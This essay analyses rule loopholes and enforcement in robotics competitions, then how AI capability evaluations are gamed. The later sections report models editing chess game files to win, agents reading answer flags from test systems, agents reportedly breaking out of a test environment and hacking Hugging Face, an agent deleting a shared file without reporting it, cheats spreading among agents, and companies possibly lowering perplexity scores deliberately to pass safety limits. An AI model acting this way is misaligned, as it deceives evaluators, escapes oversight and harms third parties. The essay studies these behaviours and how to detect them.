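Waiting was reasonable for most of the season. The race mattered mainly to alliances that could build more stacks than they had containers for, and many ordinary teams could not. FIRST also replaces its game every year, so the problem would disappear without a rule change. The case for changing the rules was stronger at the championship, where the best stackers met and a single container was most likely to decide the result. But by then the teams with fast arms had qualified under the old rules. FIRST could have avoided some of this conflict by warning teams in January that it might lower the value of containers for the championship, much as it later did with the thresholds in its 2020 game. Teams could then have considered that risk when deciding how much to spend on a faster arm.

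## Detecting violations and ruling on them

A rule deters teams only if officials are likely to notice violations and the penalty outweighs what a violation gains. For a team that cares only about winning, breaking a rule pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

If a violation earns 10 points and referees notice it half the time, the penalty must exceed 20 points for the violation to lose points on average.

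### What a foul costs

In FIRST's 2026 game, each ball in an active hub is worth 1 point, a minor foul gives the opponents 5 points and a major foul gives them 15. Shooting at the hub from outside a team's own end of the field is a major foul. Suppose a robot is in midfield with 25 balls as the match ends, too late to drive back. If it shoots and every ball goes in, its alliance gains 25 points. If the referee counts all the shots as one violation, the opponents gain 15, so the alliance comes out 10 points ahead even if the referee is certain to see it. To deter this, FIRST would need a penalty of more than 25 points, or more than 50 if referees missed half of such violations.

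That is probably why FIRST also included such shots in G211, its rule against egregious behavior, which brings a yellow or red card. It did the same with some collisions in the opening 20 seconds, when robots run without drivers. A robot that crosses the centre line in that period and hits an opponent commits a major foul. But the opponent might have been about to climb its tower for 15 points and score some balls as well, so the collision could easily be worth more than the foul. FIRST's *Team Update 07* (2026), from 3 February, lists deliberate collisions of this kind under G211. FIRST changed G211 again on 21 April, shortly before the championship, and acknowledged in *Team Update 22* (2026) that teams might have to change their strategies or autonomous programs as a result.

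For climbing robots, FIRST found a better solution than a bigger fine. At the end of a match, a robot can earn up to 30 points by climbing its tower. If the only penalty for knocking it off were a major foul, the attackers would save 30 points and pay 15. So when a robot touches an opponent that is off the ground on its tower in the last 30 seconds, FIRST gives the opponent the full 30 points for the climb as well as the 15 for the foul. An attack that referees notice now leaves the attackers 15 points worse off than if they had done nothing. It still pays if they miss it, and on average it pays when

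30 × (1 − p) > 15 × p

where p is the chance of detection. Referees therefore have to catch more than two-thirds of these attacks, which seems achievable when they are already watching the towers to score the climbs.

Cards are harder to value. A yellow card deducts no points, but a second one becomes a red card, and a red card in a qualification match leaves the team with no ranking points from that match. Suppose a team has an even chance of winning, which is worth 3 ranking points, and expects 1 bonus point either way. It can expect 2.5 points if it plays fairly. If a violation guaranteed the win, the team would get 4 points when referees missed it and none when they gave a red card. The violation would therefore raise the team's expected ranking points if the chance of detection were below 37.5 percent.

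FIRST clears yellow cards after the qualification matches. A team with no earlier cards therefore has little to lose from a yellow card in its last qualification match, though the head referee can give a red card instead. In the playoffs, a card counts against the whole alliance, which gives a team's partners a reason to make sure it follows the rules.

### Watching the teams

FIRST's referees have to watch six robots and hundreds of balls at once. FIRST admits that they are very unlikely to know whether a robot deliberately stranded an opponent on top of loose balls. It also forbids event staff to review video or photographs of a match under any circumstances. The rule doesn't include a reason, but with so many events run by volunteers, video review would cause delays and favour teams whose supporters had filmed from the right angle. Under the ban, a violation that nobody sees live goes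 unpunished.

Damage is an exception because it remains after the match. The head referee may inspect a robot afterwards and cancel a foul for damaging an opponent if there is no damage. The referee may also cancel an over-extension foul if the robot was broken, which gives some protection to a team whose damage wasn't visible from the side of the field. These inspections correct fouls that were called wrongly, but they do little to catch violations the referees missed.

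In SubT, DARPA laid out the staging area so that violations were easier to see. The human supervisor worked in a separate 16-by-12-foot space that no other team member could enter once the run had begun. A monitor could enforce this by watching for a second person in the space, without needing to understand what was on the screens.

The wireless ban for isolated crews worked similarly. It covered every kind of signal, so officials monitoring the radio spectrum could tell that something was wrong without decoding the signal. An illegal message would have been much harder to pick out during a run, when the supervisor was allowed to command robots by radio.

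DARPA also had cameras in the staging area and recorded the supervisor's displays for its broadcast. It did not mention using the recordings for enforcement, but they could have helped in a dispute, for example by showing whether a supervisor had opened an old map.

The virtual competition left the best evidence. Each run produced a log of every report, its time and the resulting score change, and staff could use the log to replay the run. Each team's software also ran many times. Officials would still have to recognize an exploit when they saw it, but if it was part of the program's normal behavior, it would probably show up in any run they replayed, so one or two replays per team might be enough. An exploit that appeared in only one run out of 24 would be much easier to miss, though it would also add less to an averaged score.

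DARPA could disqualify a team it caught cheating, but this threat deters favourites much more than outsiders, who have less to lose. Suppose secret help would add ten percentage points to any team's chance of winning. A favourite whose chance rose from 40 to 50 percent would gain from cheating only if the risk of being caught were below 20 percent. An outsider whose chance rose from 2 to 12 percent would gain at any risk below 83 percent. Officials with too few monitors might therefore want to watch the weaker teams closely, although an outsider's cheating is also less likely to decide the prize.

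### A foul the software could not judge

The RoboCup Small Size League has gone furthest in automating the detection of violations. Overhead cameras track its wheeled soccer robots by the coloured patterns on their tops, and programs called automatic referees use the tracking data to call fouls. Before a tournament that was to be played under entirely new rules, the league had two pushing fouls, one for pushing a defender inside its own defense area and one for pushing any robot more than 0.2 metres.

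The programs detected the first kind reliably. They produced many false positives for the second, as the RoboCup Small Size League told its teams three weeks before the tournament, probably because the cameras record where robots are but not how hard they press on each other. Two robots that travel 20 centimetres in contact may be pushing each other or just chasing the same ball.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when legal contact is common. Suppose robots touch 200 times in a match and only five of those contacts are real pushes. A program that caught all five but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would call about 15 fouls, ten of them false. Under the league's current rules, every third foul brings a yellow card, which removes one of the team's robots for two minutes of playing time. If the false calls were split evenly between the teams, each team would lose a robot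 at least once because of them.

The distance limit also let real offences through. A robot could shove an opponent aside just as a pass arrived and commit no foul if it moved the opponent less than 0.2 metres. The league therefore dropped the limit and gave these decisions back to the human referee. Under the new wording, a robot committed a foul only if it exerted force, and slipping wheels were mentioned as a possible sign of this. The league left the defense-area foul to the software and combined it with the rule against touching the goalkeeper.

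Three weeks is very late to change a rule, and teams that had relied on short pushes had to stop using them. But the league said it had tried to keep the effect on strategies small, and keeping the old rule would have led to many wrong calls at the tournament.

An organizer should therefore define a foul by something that the person or program enforcing it can observe. A distance limit was a poor rule for software that could not tell pushing from travelling together, even though it looks more objective than "force". A person beside the field can often see which robot's wheels are slipping. Under the current rules of the RoboCup Small Size League, a human still decides whether a robot is pushing, and neither team is at fault if both robots push with similar force.

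The league's rule on crashes suits software much better, because the cameras can measure everything it depends on. The program takes the difference between the two robots' velocities and measures how much of it lies along the line between them. If this closing speed is more than 1.5 metres a second, the faster robot has committed a foul, or both have if their speeds are within 0.3 metres a second of each other. Two robots that meet head-on at 1 metre a second each have a closing speed of 2, so both are at fault. If they scrape past each other side by side at the same speeds, the closing speed is near zero and there is no foul.

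The software still measures a proxy for bad driving, and a team might exploit it. A robot that stops suddenly in front of a fast opponent can cause a crash that the software attributes to the opponent. The human referee can override any automatic decision, which is probably the best defence against this.

The league also lets several automatic referees decide by majority vote. If three programs each wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent contacts, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would wrongly flag only 0.7 percent, and the ten false calls in the example would fall to one or two. But the programs get their data from the same cameras, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

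### Losing on purpose

Some exploits happen off the field or consist of doing nothing. In FIRST's qualification matches, a team's partner in one match is also its rival in the rankings. FIRST gives the example of a team that asks another not to climb at the end of a match, so that one of the second team's partners misses a ranking point. To a referee, the skipped climb looks the same as an ordinary failure to climb.

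If a robot fails to climb by accident 10 percent of the time and its team keeps it down on purpose 1 percent of the time, only about one missed climb in eleven is deliberate. A referee who punished every suspicious failure would therefore usually be wrong. A request to lose is easier to prove, because at least one other team heard it. FIRST forbids both making such a request and agreeing to one.

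FIRST's rule against losing on purpose to manipulate the rankings dates from 2023. It is the hardest of these rules to enforce because there may be no outside witness when a team acts alone. FIRST's *Team Update 00* (2023) explains that the rule is not meant to punish alternate strategies. The penalty was a discussion with the team, but violations would probably escalate quickly to cards and might lead to dismissal from the event.

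That left much to the officials' judgment. For 2024, FIRST changed the penalty to a verbal warning for the first violation and a yellow card for later ones (*Team Update 18*, 2024). The new penalty was clearer but weak. A team could throw two matches and receive only a warning and a yellow card, without losing a ranking point. FIRST's *Team Update 00* (2025) raised the penalty for a repeated violation to a red card, and that penalty remained in 2026.

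Even a red card does little to a team that has just thrown a match, because it takes away the ranking points from that match, and the team has few left to lose. The card hurts the team that asked it to lose more, because FIRST applies the card to that team's own current or most recent match, which it may have won.

### Fouls by agreement and fouls by force

Opponents can also break a rule together. FIRST awards 30 climbing points to a robot that an opponent touches on its tower, and at ordinary events an alliance earns a bonus ranking point if its climbs total at least 50 points. Suppose all three robots on each side can reach only the lowest level, worth 10 points each. Each alliance would normally score 30. But if one robot from each alliance touches the other while both are climbing, each side receives 30 points for that robot and 10 for each of the others, for a total of 50. The two major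 fouls cancel out, and both alliances get the bonus.

FIRST uses a deal like this as its example of illegal collusion. The remedy for one exploit had created another, because the compensation was valuable enough for opponents to arrange the foul. In 2025, FIRST extended the ban to cover collusion with any other team. It now gives a yellow card for collusion and makes the alliance ineligible for the bonus ranking points, so teams gain nothing from a deal that officials discover. Officials still have to distinguish a deal from clumsy driving, and they may not be able to without a witness.

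Some teams try to make an opponent commit a foul. A robot might push an opponent under the hub so that the opponent illegally catches falling balls. If referees looked only at the catch, the robot that pushed would benefit. FIRST therefore cancels the penalty for the team that was forced into the foul and penalizes the team that forced it.

Ordinary defence can also push robots into places they are not supposed to be. In March 2024, FIRST published examples to distinguish this from deliberately forcing an opponent into a violation. It would not penalize a defensive bump that happened to send an opponent into a protected zone, or a push that moved a robot into a zone from just outside it. Pushing a robot into the zone from more than four feet away could be a violation if the referee thought it was deliberate. Referees can use the distance as a guide, but they still have to judge the driver's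 purpose.

The penalty has also become harsher. In 2024 it was an ordinary foul, then a technical foul if repeated. In 2025 FIRST raised it to a major foul, then a yellow card. By 2026, FIRST had put the exception for standard play into the rule itself, where it carries more weight than in an explanatory note.

### A promise not to use loopholes

For the 2026–27 season of its Tech Challenge, FIRST (2026) tried to reduce the number of teams that look for such opportunities. Every team must follow a Competition Integrity Contract, which has two parts. The Sporting Ethics Code protects the competition, and the Behavior Guidelines cover matters such as respect, safety and helping other teams.

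Under the ethics code, a team promises never to intentionally violate the spirit of a rule and to follow all regulations, "even the ones that are not checked". It also promises not to seek an advantage through loopholes, and to look to a rule's intent when the wording is ambiguous. Finally, it promises to report suspected violations politely to event staff and not to investigate or publicly accuse anyone.

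FIRST's staff say teams have become so good that it is increasingly hard to protect the competition's integrity. Under the earlier, more detailed manuals, volunteers had to watch for and record every incident. FIRST now wants them to look for broader behavior. For example, a referee would judge whether a robot is strategically blocking its opponents from their gate, whereas before, entering the gate zone was enough for a violation. This is easier for volunteers, but the rulings are somewhat less consistent than under literal rules.

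The contract makes sense as a response to weak detection. If nobody is likely to notice a violation, an organizer can raise the penalty or try to make teams less willing to commit one, and FIRST does both. Serious violations go to the event director or headquarters, which may disqualify a team from current or future events. After an investigation, headquarters may suspend a team or individual or remove them from the program permanently, and even a 1 percent chance of permanent removal could outweigh a few points in one match.

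But severe penalties are useful only if officials are willing to impose them. A volunteer may hesitate to report teenagers for a clever strategy if the case could end in expulsion. The contract also makes using a loophole a breach of the ethics code, even though doing so breaks no specific rule. A team with an unusual idea then has to decide whether it has found a loophole or an innovation, and people disagreed about that when a wall follower won the micromouse prize.

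Rival teams are often best at detecting violations, since they study each other's matches closely and know what to look for. The ban on investigating and accusing keeps students from hounding each other, which is important in a school league, but it may also mean that officials receive fewer reports of violations, or reports with less evidence. The season began only in September 2026, so it is too early to know how teams will behave under the contract.

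### Disputes and replays

Officials make mistakes, so teams need a way to challenge them. In SubT's physical competition, a team leader could fill in a dispute card and hand it to an official within 30 minutes of the end of a run. DARPA's chief judge reviewed it, and the judge's decision was final.

Because the eight teams in the final made hour-long runs, the short deadline would have forced most of them to file disputes before they knew how many points they needed. This side effect was useful because a team that knew it had lost by one point would have had a strong reason to search its records for a questionable ruling. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied, so a single successful dispute could have decided the first prize.

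The RoboCup Small Size League penalizes teams for unsuccessful challenges to referee decisions. Each team has three challenge flags and four timeouts. Every challenge uses up a flag, and the team also loses a timeout if the referee was right. This discourages teams from contesting everything, but a team with no timeouts left cannot challenge even an obvious mistake.

FIRST lets teams question rulings but gives their questions less weight. Up to two members of a team, including at least one student, may ask the head referee to explain a ruling. FIRST tells referees not to keep their own detailed record of fouls, so they may be unable to say when a particular foul happened. The lack of notes and video leaves a team little chance of getting a decision changed, but it lets volunteers keep a long day of matches on schedule.

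FIRST may replay a match if a fault in the field or its equipment affected the result. This could tempt a losing alliance to break something to get a replay, so FIRST specified in 2024 that damage from a robot's abuse of the field does not count as a fault when it affects that robot's own alliance. FIRST also does not allow a playoff match to be replayed once the tournament has moved on to the next round.

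DARPA had a similar rule for SubT runs it had to stop because of weather or an emergency. A team could be eligible for another attempt only if the cause was outside its control, which removed the incentive to create an emergency when a run was going badly. A second attempt would still have been an advantage, because the team would already have seen part of the course.

The officials' own software can also cause errors. At one event in 2024, a fault shortened a period in which some goals were worth extra points. FIRST fixed the fault but let all the results stand. In 2026, FIRST's *Newton Match Timing* explained a timing problem that arose after FIRST rewrote the software that runs the match clocks. The old software sent each display the time remaining, so a display that missed a message would have corrected itself a second later. The new software instead sent an instruction to subtract one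 second, so a display that missed a message could stay a second behind. FIRST had noticed no timing problems during its practice event or the first two weeks of competition.

### The net in the box

Disputes are hardest to settle when nobody has broken a written rule. In the 2015 season of BattleBots, a robot called Complete Control carried a net into the arena, hidden in what looked like a gift-wrapped box. The net tangled the spinning weapon of the opposing robot, Ghost Raptor, and officials stopped the fight. Complete Control's builders argued that the season's rules did not forbid nets. The officials ordered a rematch without the net, and Ghost Raptor won.

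Letting the result stand would have encouraged other builders to bring nets, and fights between tangled robots make poor television. Disqualifying Complete Control would have punished its builders for something the rules had not prohibited. A rematch avoided both problems and was probably closest to what the teams had expected when they entered.

It was a weak deterrent, though. Suppose the two robots were evenly matched and the builders thought there was a 30 percent chance that officials would accept the net. They would win outright if officials accepted it and have an even chance in a rematch if not, so their overall chance of winning would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. Asking the officials first would have given them the same chance, so they had nothing to lose by keeping the net secret. SPARC, by contrast, warns combat-robot builders that they could be disqualified for this kind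 of surprise. If officials disqualified the robot whenever they rejected the net, the chance of winning with a secret net would fall to 30 percent, and builders would do better to ask first.

A rematch also settles only one fight. To keep nets out of later fights, the organizers have to change the rules, and a change during an event is unfair to anyone who has prepared a similar device. The RoboCup Small Size League permits such changes only for major problems, between phases of the tournament, and with the agreement of every team leader. That protects teams from sudden changes, but it also lets any team that is winning because of the loophole block the change.

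## How AI capability evaluations are gamed

A *capability evaluation* is a test meant to show what an AI system can do. In a robotics contest, the people who build the machine also look for the loopholes. In an AI evaluation, the developer can tailor its entry to the test, and the model can also find a shortcut during the test that the developer didn't plan. Evidence about the developer comes mostly from what it submitted and how it set up the test, while evidence about the model comes from the logs of its runs.

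### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model there before release and retract scores. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

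Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose all 27 are equally good and each measured rating has a typical random error of 5 points. The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for a company that tests two versions and zero for a company that tests one. DARPA's Tunnel Circuit rewarded luck in a similar way by counting the better of two runs.

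In practice the versions would have differed in quality, and picking the best of them is ordinary product development. The leaderboard's operators can remove the effect of luck by rating the released version only on new votes. But a company that has tested 27 versions has also learned a lot about what Arena's voters like, and new votes from the same kind of people would not correct for that.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and is now called Arena, disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but also said it planned improvements. Among other things, it objected to the claim that open models made up only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard. It put the share at 40.9 percent in its official statistics for April 2025. The gap is so large that the two sides probably defined "open" differently. LMArena's figure weakens the argument that the leaderboard neglects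 open models, but it has no bearing on whether choosing among 27 private scores inflates the published one.

### Training on the test

Companies with more access to Arena's data can also train on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard by up to 112 percent in relative terms, for example from 20 to about 42. ArenaHard's test questions are drawn from the same source as Arena's data, so such training should help most there. The researchers concluded that models were becoming fitted to Arena instead of improving in general.

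It is harder to tell whether a model has seen the answers to a particular test, but errors in the answer key sometimes help. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, contain errors. A model that knew every subject perfectly would lose most of those points, so the newsletter puts the highest honest score at about 93 percent. With four options per question, guessing on the faulty ones would raise this only to about 95 percent. To score 97 percent, a model would have to match the key on more than half of the faulty questions, most likely by having memorized it.

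The leading models scored below that point. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. If GPT-4.1 got every faulty question wrong, it answered about 96 percent of the sound ones correctly. Some of that performance may be memorization, because the questions had been public for years. But few people who have used both GPT-3 and GPT-4.1 would attribute the 46-point difference to memorized answers. By then, MMLU's main problem was that the best models had too little room left to improve.

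### The same model in two harnesses

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and attempts during a test. It can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize. The model plays small turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although the company said the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, the software that runs the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed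 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness, as in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider's.

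Two later models also have scores from both kinds of harness. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard harness, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7 percent, presumably with Anthropic's harness.

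| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the provider's harness and second, behind Fable 5.2, with the standard one. A company could truthfully advertise only the higher ranking, even though it depends heavily on which harness is used.

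Still, calling OpenAI's settings an exploit would be an exaggeration. They give the model no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. The case for calling them an exploit would be stronger if the harness contained hints about the games. ARC Prize defends the standard version because it compares all models through the same simple interface, and because it thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. For a customer choosing a product, the score with OpenAI's settings is more useful.

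The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the standard harness measured note-taking as much as game-playing. With only its notes, the model scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With its memory intact, it scored at least 96.7 percent, even with no extra reasoning.

These scores reflect real ability. On 96 percent of levels, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human who completed the level, which it could not have done by trying everything. OpenAI's official score on the standard version also rose without help from the harness, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months.

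ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run programs. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no way to run code.

### A score that developers might want to make worse

Developers normally want high scores, but they would want low ones if a high score stopped them from training a stronger model. That possibility came up in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Companies would agree not to pass certain limits until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

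Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into short pieces called tokens, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a company close to the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse than it is.

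*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a company training a model never to use the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could do the same thing to a lesser degree. If a model gave 1 percent of tokens a thousandth of the probability it should, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, and its perplexity by about 7 percent. That might be enough to bring a model that was slightly over the limit under it.

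Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think competent auditors could catch much of this by reading the training code and data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even competent auditors would find some cases difficult, because a company might have good technical reasons for changing how it divides text into tokens or for training its model to predict several tokens at once. Micromouse judges had a similar problem deciding whether a wall follower was a trick or good engineering.

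Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes two of Anthropic's concerns. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at tasks and the ones that earn a reward are reinforced.

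There is good evidence that perplexity leaves out a lot. According to Lorica, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss before reinforcement learning but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this also held for the leading companies' models, a complete freeze on perplexity would at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so exactly to those models, especially if companies had no other way left to improve.

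Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not account for advances after the first stage of training. The disagreement is more about whether a partial limit is worth having. Larsen and colleagues think it is, although they too expect companies to keep discovering better training methods under the limit, and warn that a company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and think the companies could then amend the standard. They also consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki's proposal did not name one.

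### Shortcuts that models find

Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning also applies to testing. A model rewarded for an unintended solution in training will tend to produce more solutions like it. Researchers call specification gaming by an AI system *reward hacking*, whether it happens in training or in a test. NIST, the US standards institute, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, warns that models may have had chances to learn such strategies before evaluators test them.

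Evaluators usually call this behavior cheating, even when no instruction forbade it, but much of it would count as an exploit by the standards of the robotics contests.

In a well-known chess experiment, the research group Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the study's revised version. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36 percent of 123 runs.

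Because the models could not win honestly, the researchers could treat any win as an exploit. But a model's behavior on an impossible task, where it has no legitimate option, gives little idea of how often it would take a shortcut on a task it could do.

Models also take shortcuts in tests they can pass honestly. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) gets information it was not supposed to have. One example is from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software projects. The projects' programmers have already fixed those faults, so an agent that can access the later version can copy the repair.

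InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Their score on that evaluation would not have shown how well they could do its tasks. But breaking into a company takes the kind of skill that a cybersecurity test is supposed to detect, so an evaluator who only recorded a failed or invalid run would have missed the most important result. The chess case is different because editing a file doesn't demonstrate any skill at chess.

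### How much a score can be inflated

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports the largest effect. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. To pass a task, a model had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the testing system's files.

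With the ordinary instructions, models passed about 210 of 506 runs (41.5 percent), but about 78 of those passes (37.1 percent) involved cheating. That leaves about 132 runs (26.1 percent) in which the model solved the task. The most inflated individual score was about five times what the model would have earned without cheating.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites NIST's figure of 0.3 percent of all logs for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and another study's figure of 3.4 percent of successful runs. The cheated passes Kouremetis found make up about 15 percent of all runs, roughly fifty times NIST's figure, and their share of successful runs is about eleven times the other study's.

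The models and test set-ups differed as well, and an agent without an internet connection cannot look up a solution. NIST also used old data collected for other purposes. Its staff checked every reported case by hand, which guards against false accusations, but the software that selected runs for them to check may have missed some cases, so the 0.3 percent is best treated as a minimum. NIST says its figures show what its tool detected and are not a firm statement about any model.

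### Telling models not to cheat

Kouremetis also tried adding rules. One version of the instructions told models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for the answer. The strictest version listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. The 33.0 percent apparently includes unsuccessful attempts, since only 15 percent of runs had passes obtained by cheating.

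That is a large improvement for a few sentences of text. But eight models still produced cheated passes under the strictest instructions, even though this broke an explicit rule. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system, so evaluators who checked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked.

Cheating increased in four models under some of the new instructions. Each model had 23 tasks, apparently run once each, so one extra case of cheating changes a model's rate by more than four percentage points, and some of those increases may be chance. The overall drop is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of runs.

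### Differences between models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing comparisons of how often AI agents cheat in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

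| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA.

How often a model cheats probably depends more on how its company trained it than on how capable it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about fifteen times as often as Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's scenarios, but their scores are fairly close on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, at 89.2 and 93.8 percent in ARC Prize's results. Weaker models may also cheat more because they fail more often at the real task.

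An average over scenarios can hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, almost the same as Fable 5.2. A model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario would also score 4 percent. But a customer whose work resembled the one scenario where the first model cheated would see much more cheating from that model than from the second.

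The low rates at the top of the table suggest that developers can greatly reduce this behavior. They also give companies a new score to compete on. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, much as DARPA hid its virtual scenarios, but a company can still write its own scenarios that resemble the published examples and train on those.

### Cheating that spreads

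Most tests run one agent at a time. When agents can read each other's work, one agent's shortcut becomes available to all of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Preregistration makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

The agents had to produce work that passed an automatic check. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

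Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from using it. When Vaid changed only the cheat's label from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. This may be because agents can learn the trick even from a rejected cheat.

The effect also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose earlier record was empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

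The instruction about visible tests may have encouraged some of this, since an agent could reasonably read it to mean that nothing else counted. But the instruction does not explain the gap between 70 and 32 percent, or between 44 and 2. An evaluator who lets hundreds of agents share notes cannot treat their results as hundreds of separate measurements, because one agent that finds a flaw in the test may raise the whole group's score.

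### Finding it in the logs

Evaluators can look for cheating by retesting the finished work or by reading how the agent produced it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared both approaches on programming problems. They built an environment where agents could easily cheat, for instance by writing a program that contained the expected answers to the visible tests or by editing the test files. They then tried to detect cheating with hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work, and compared all three with human review.

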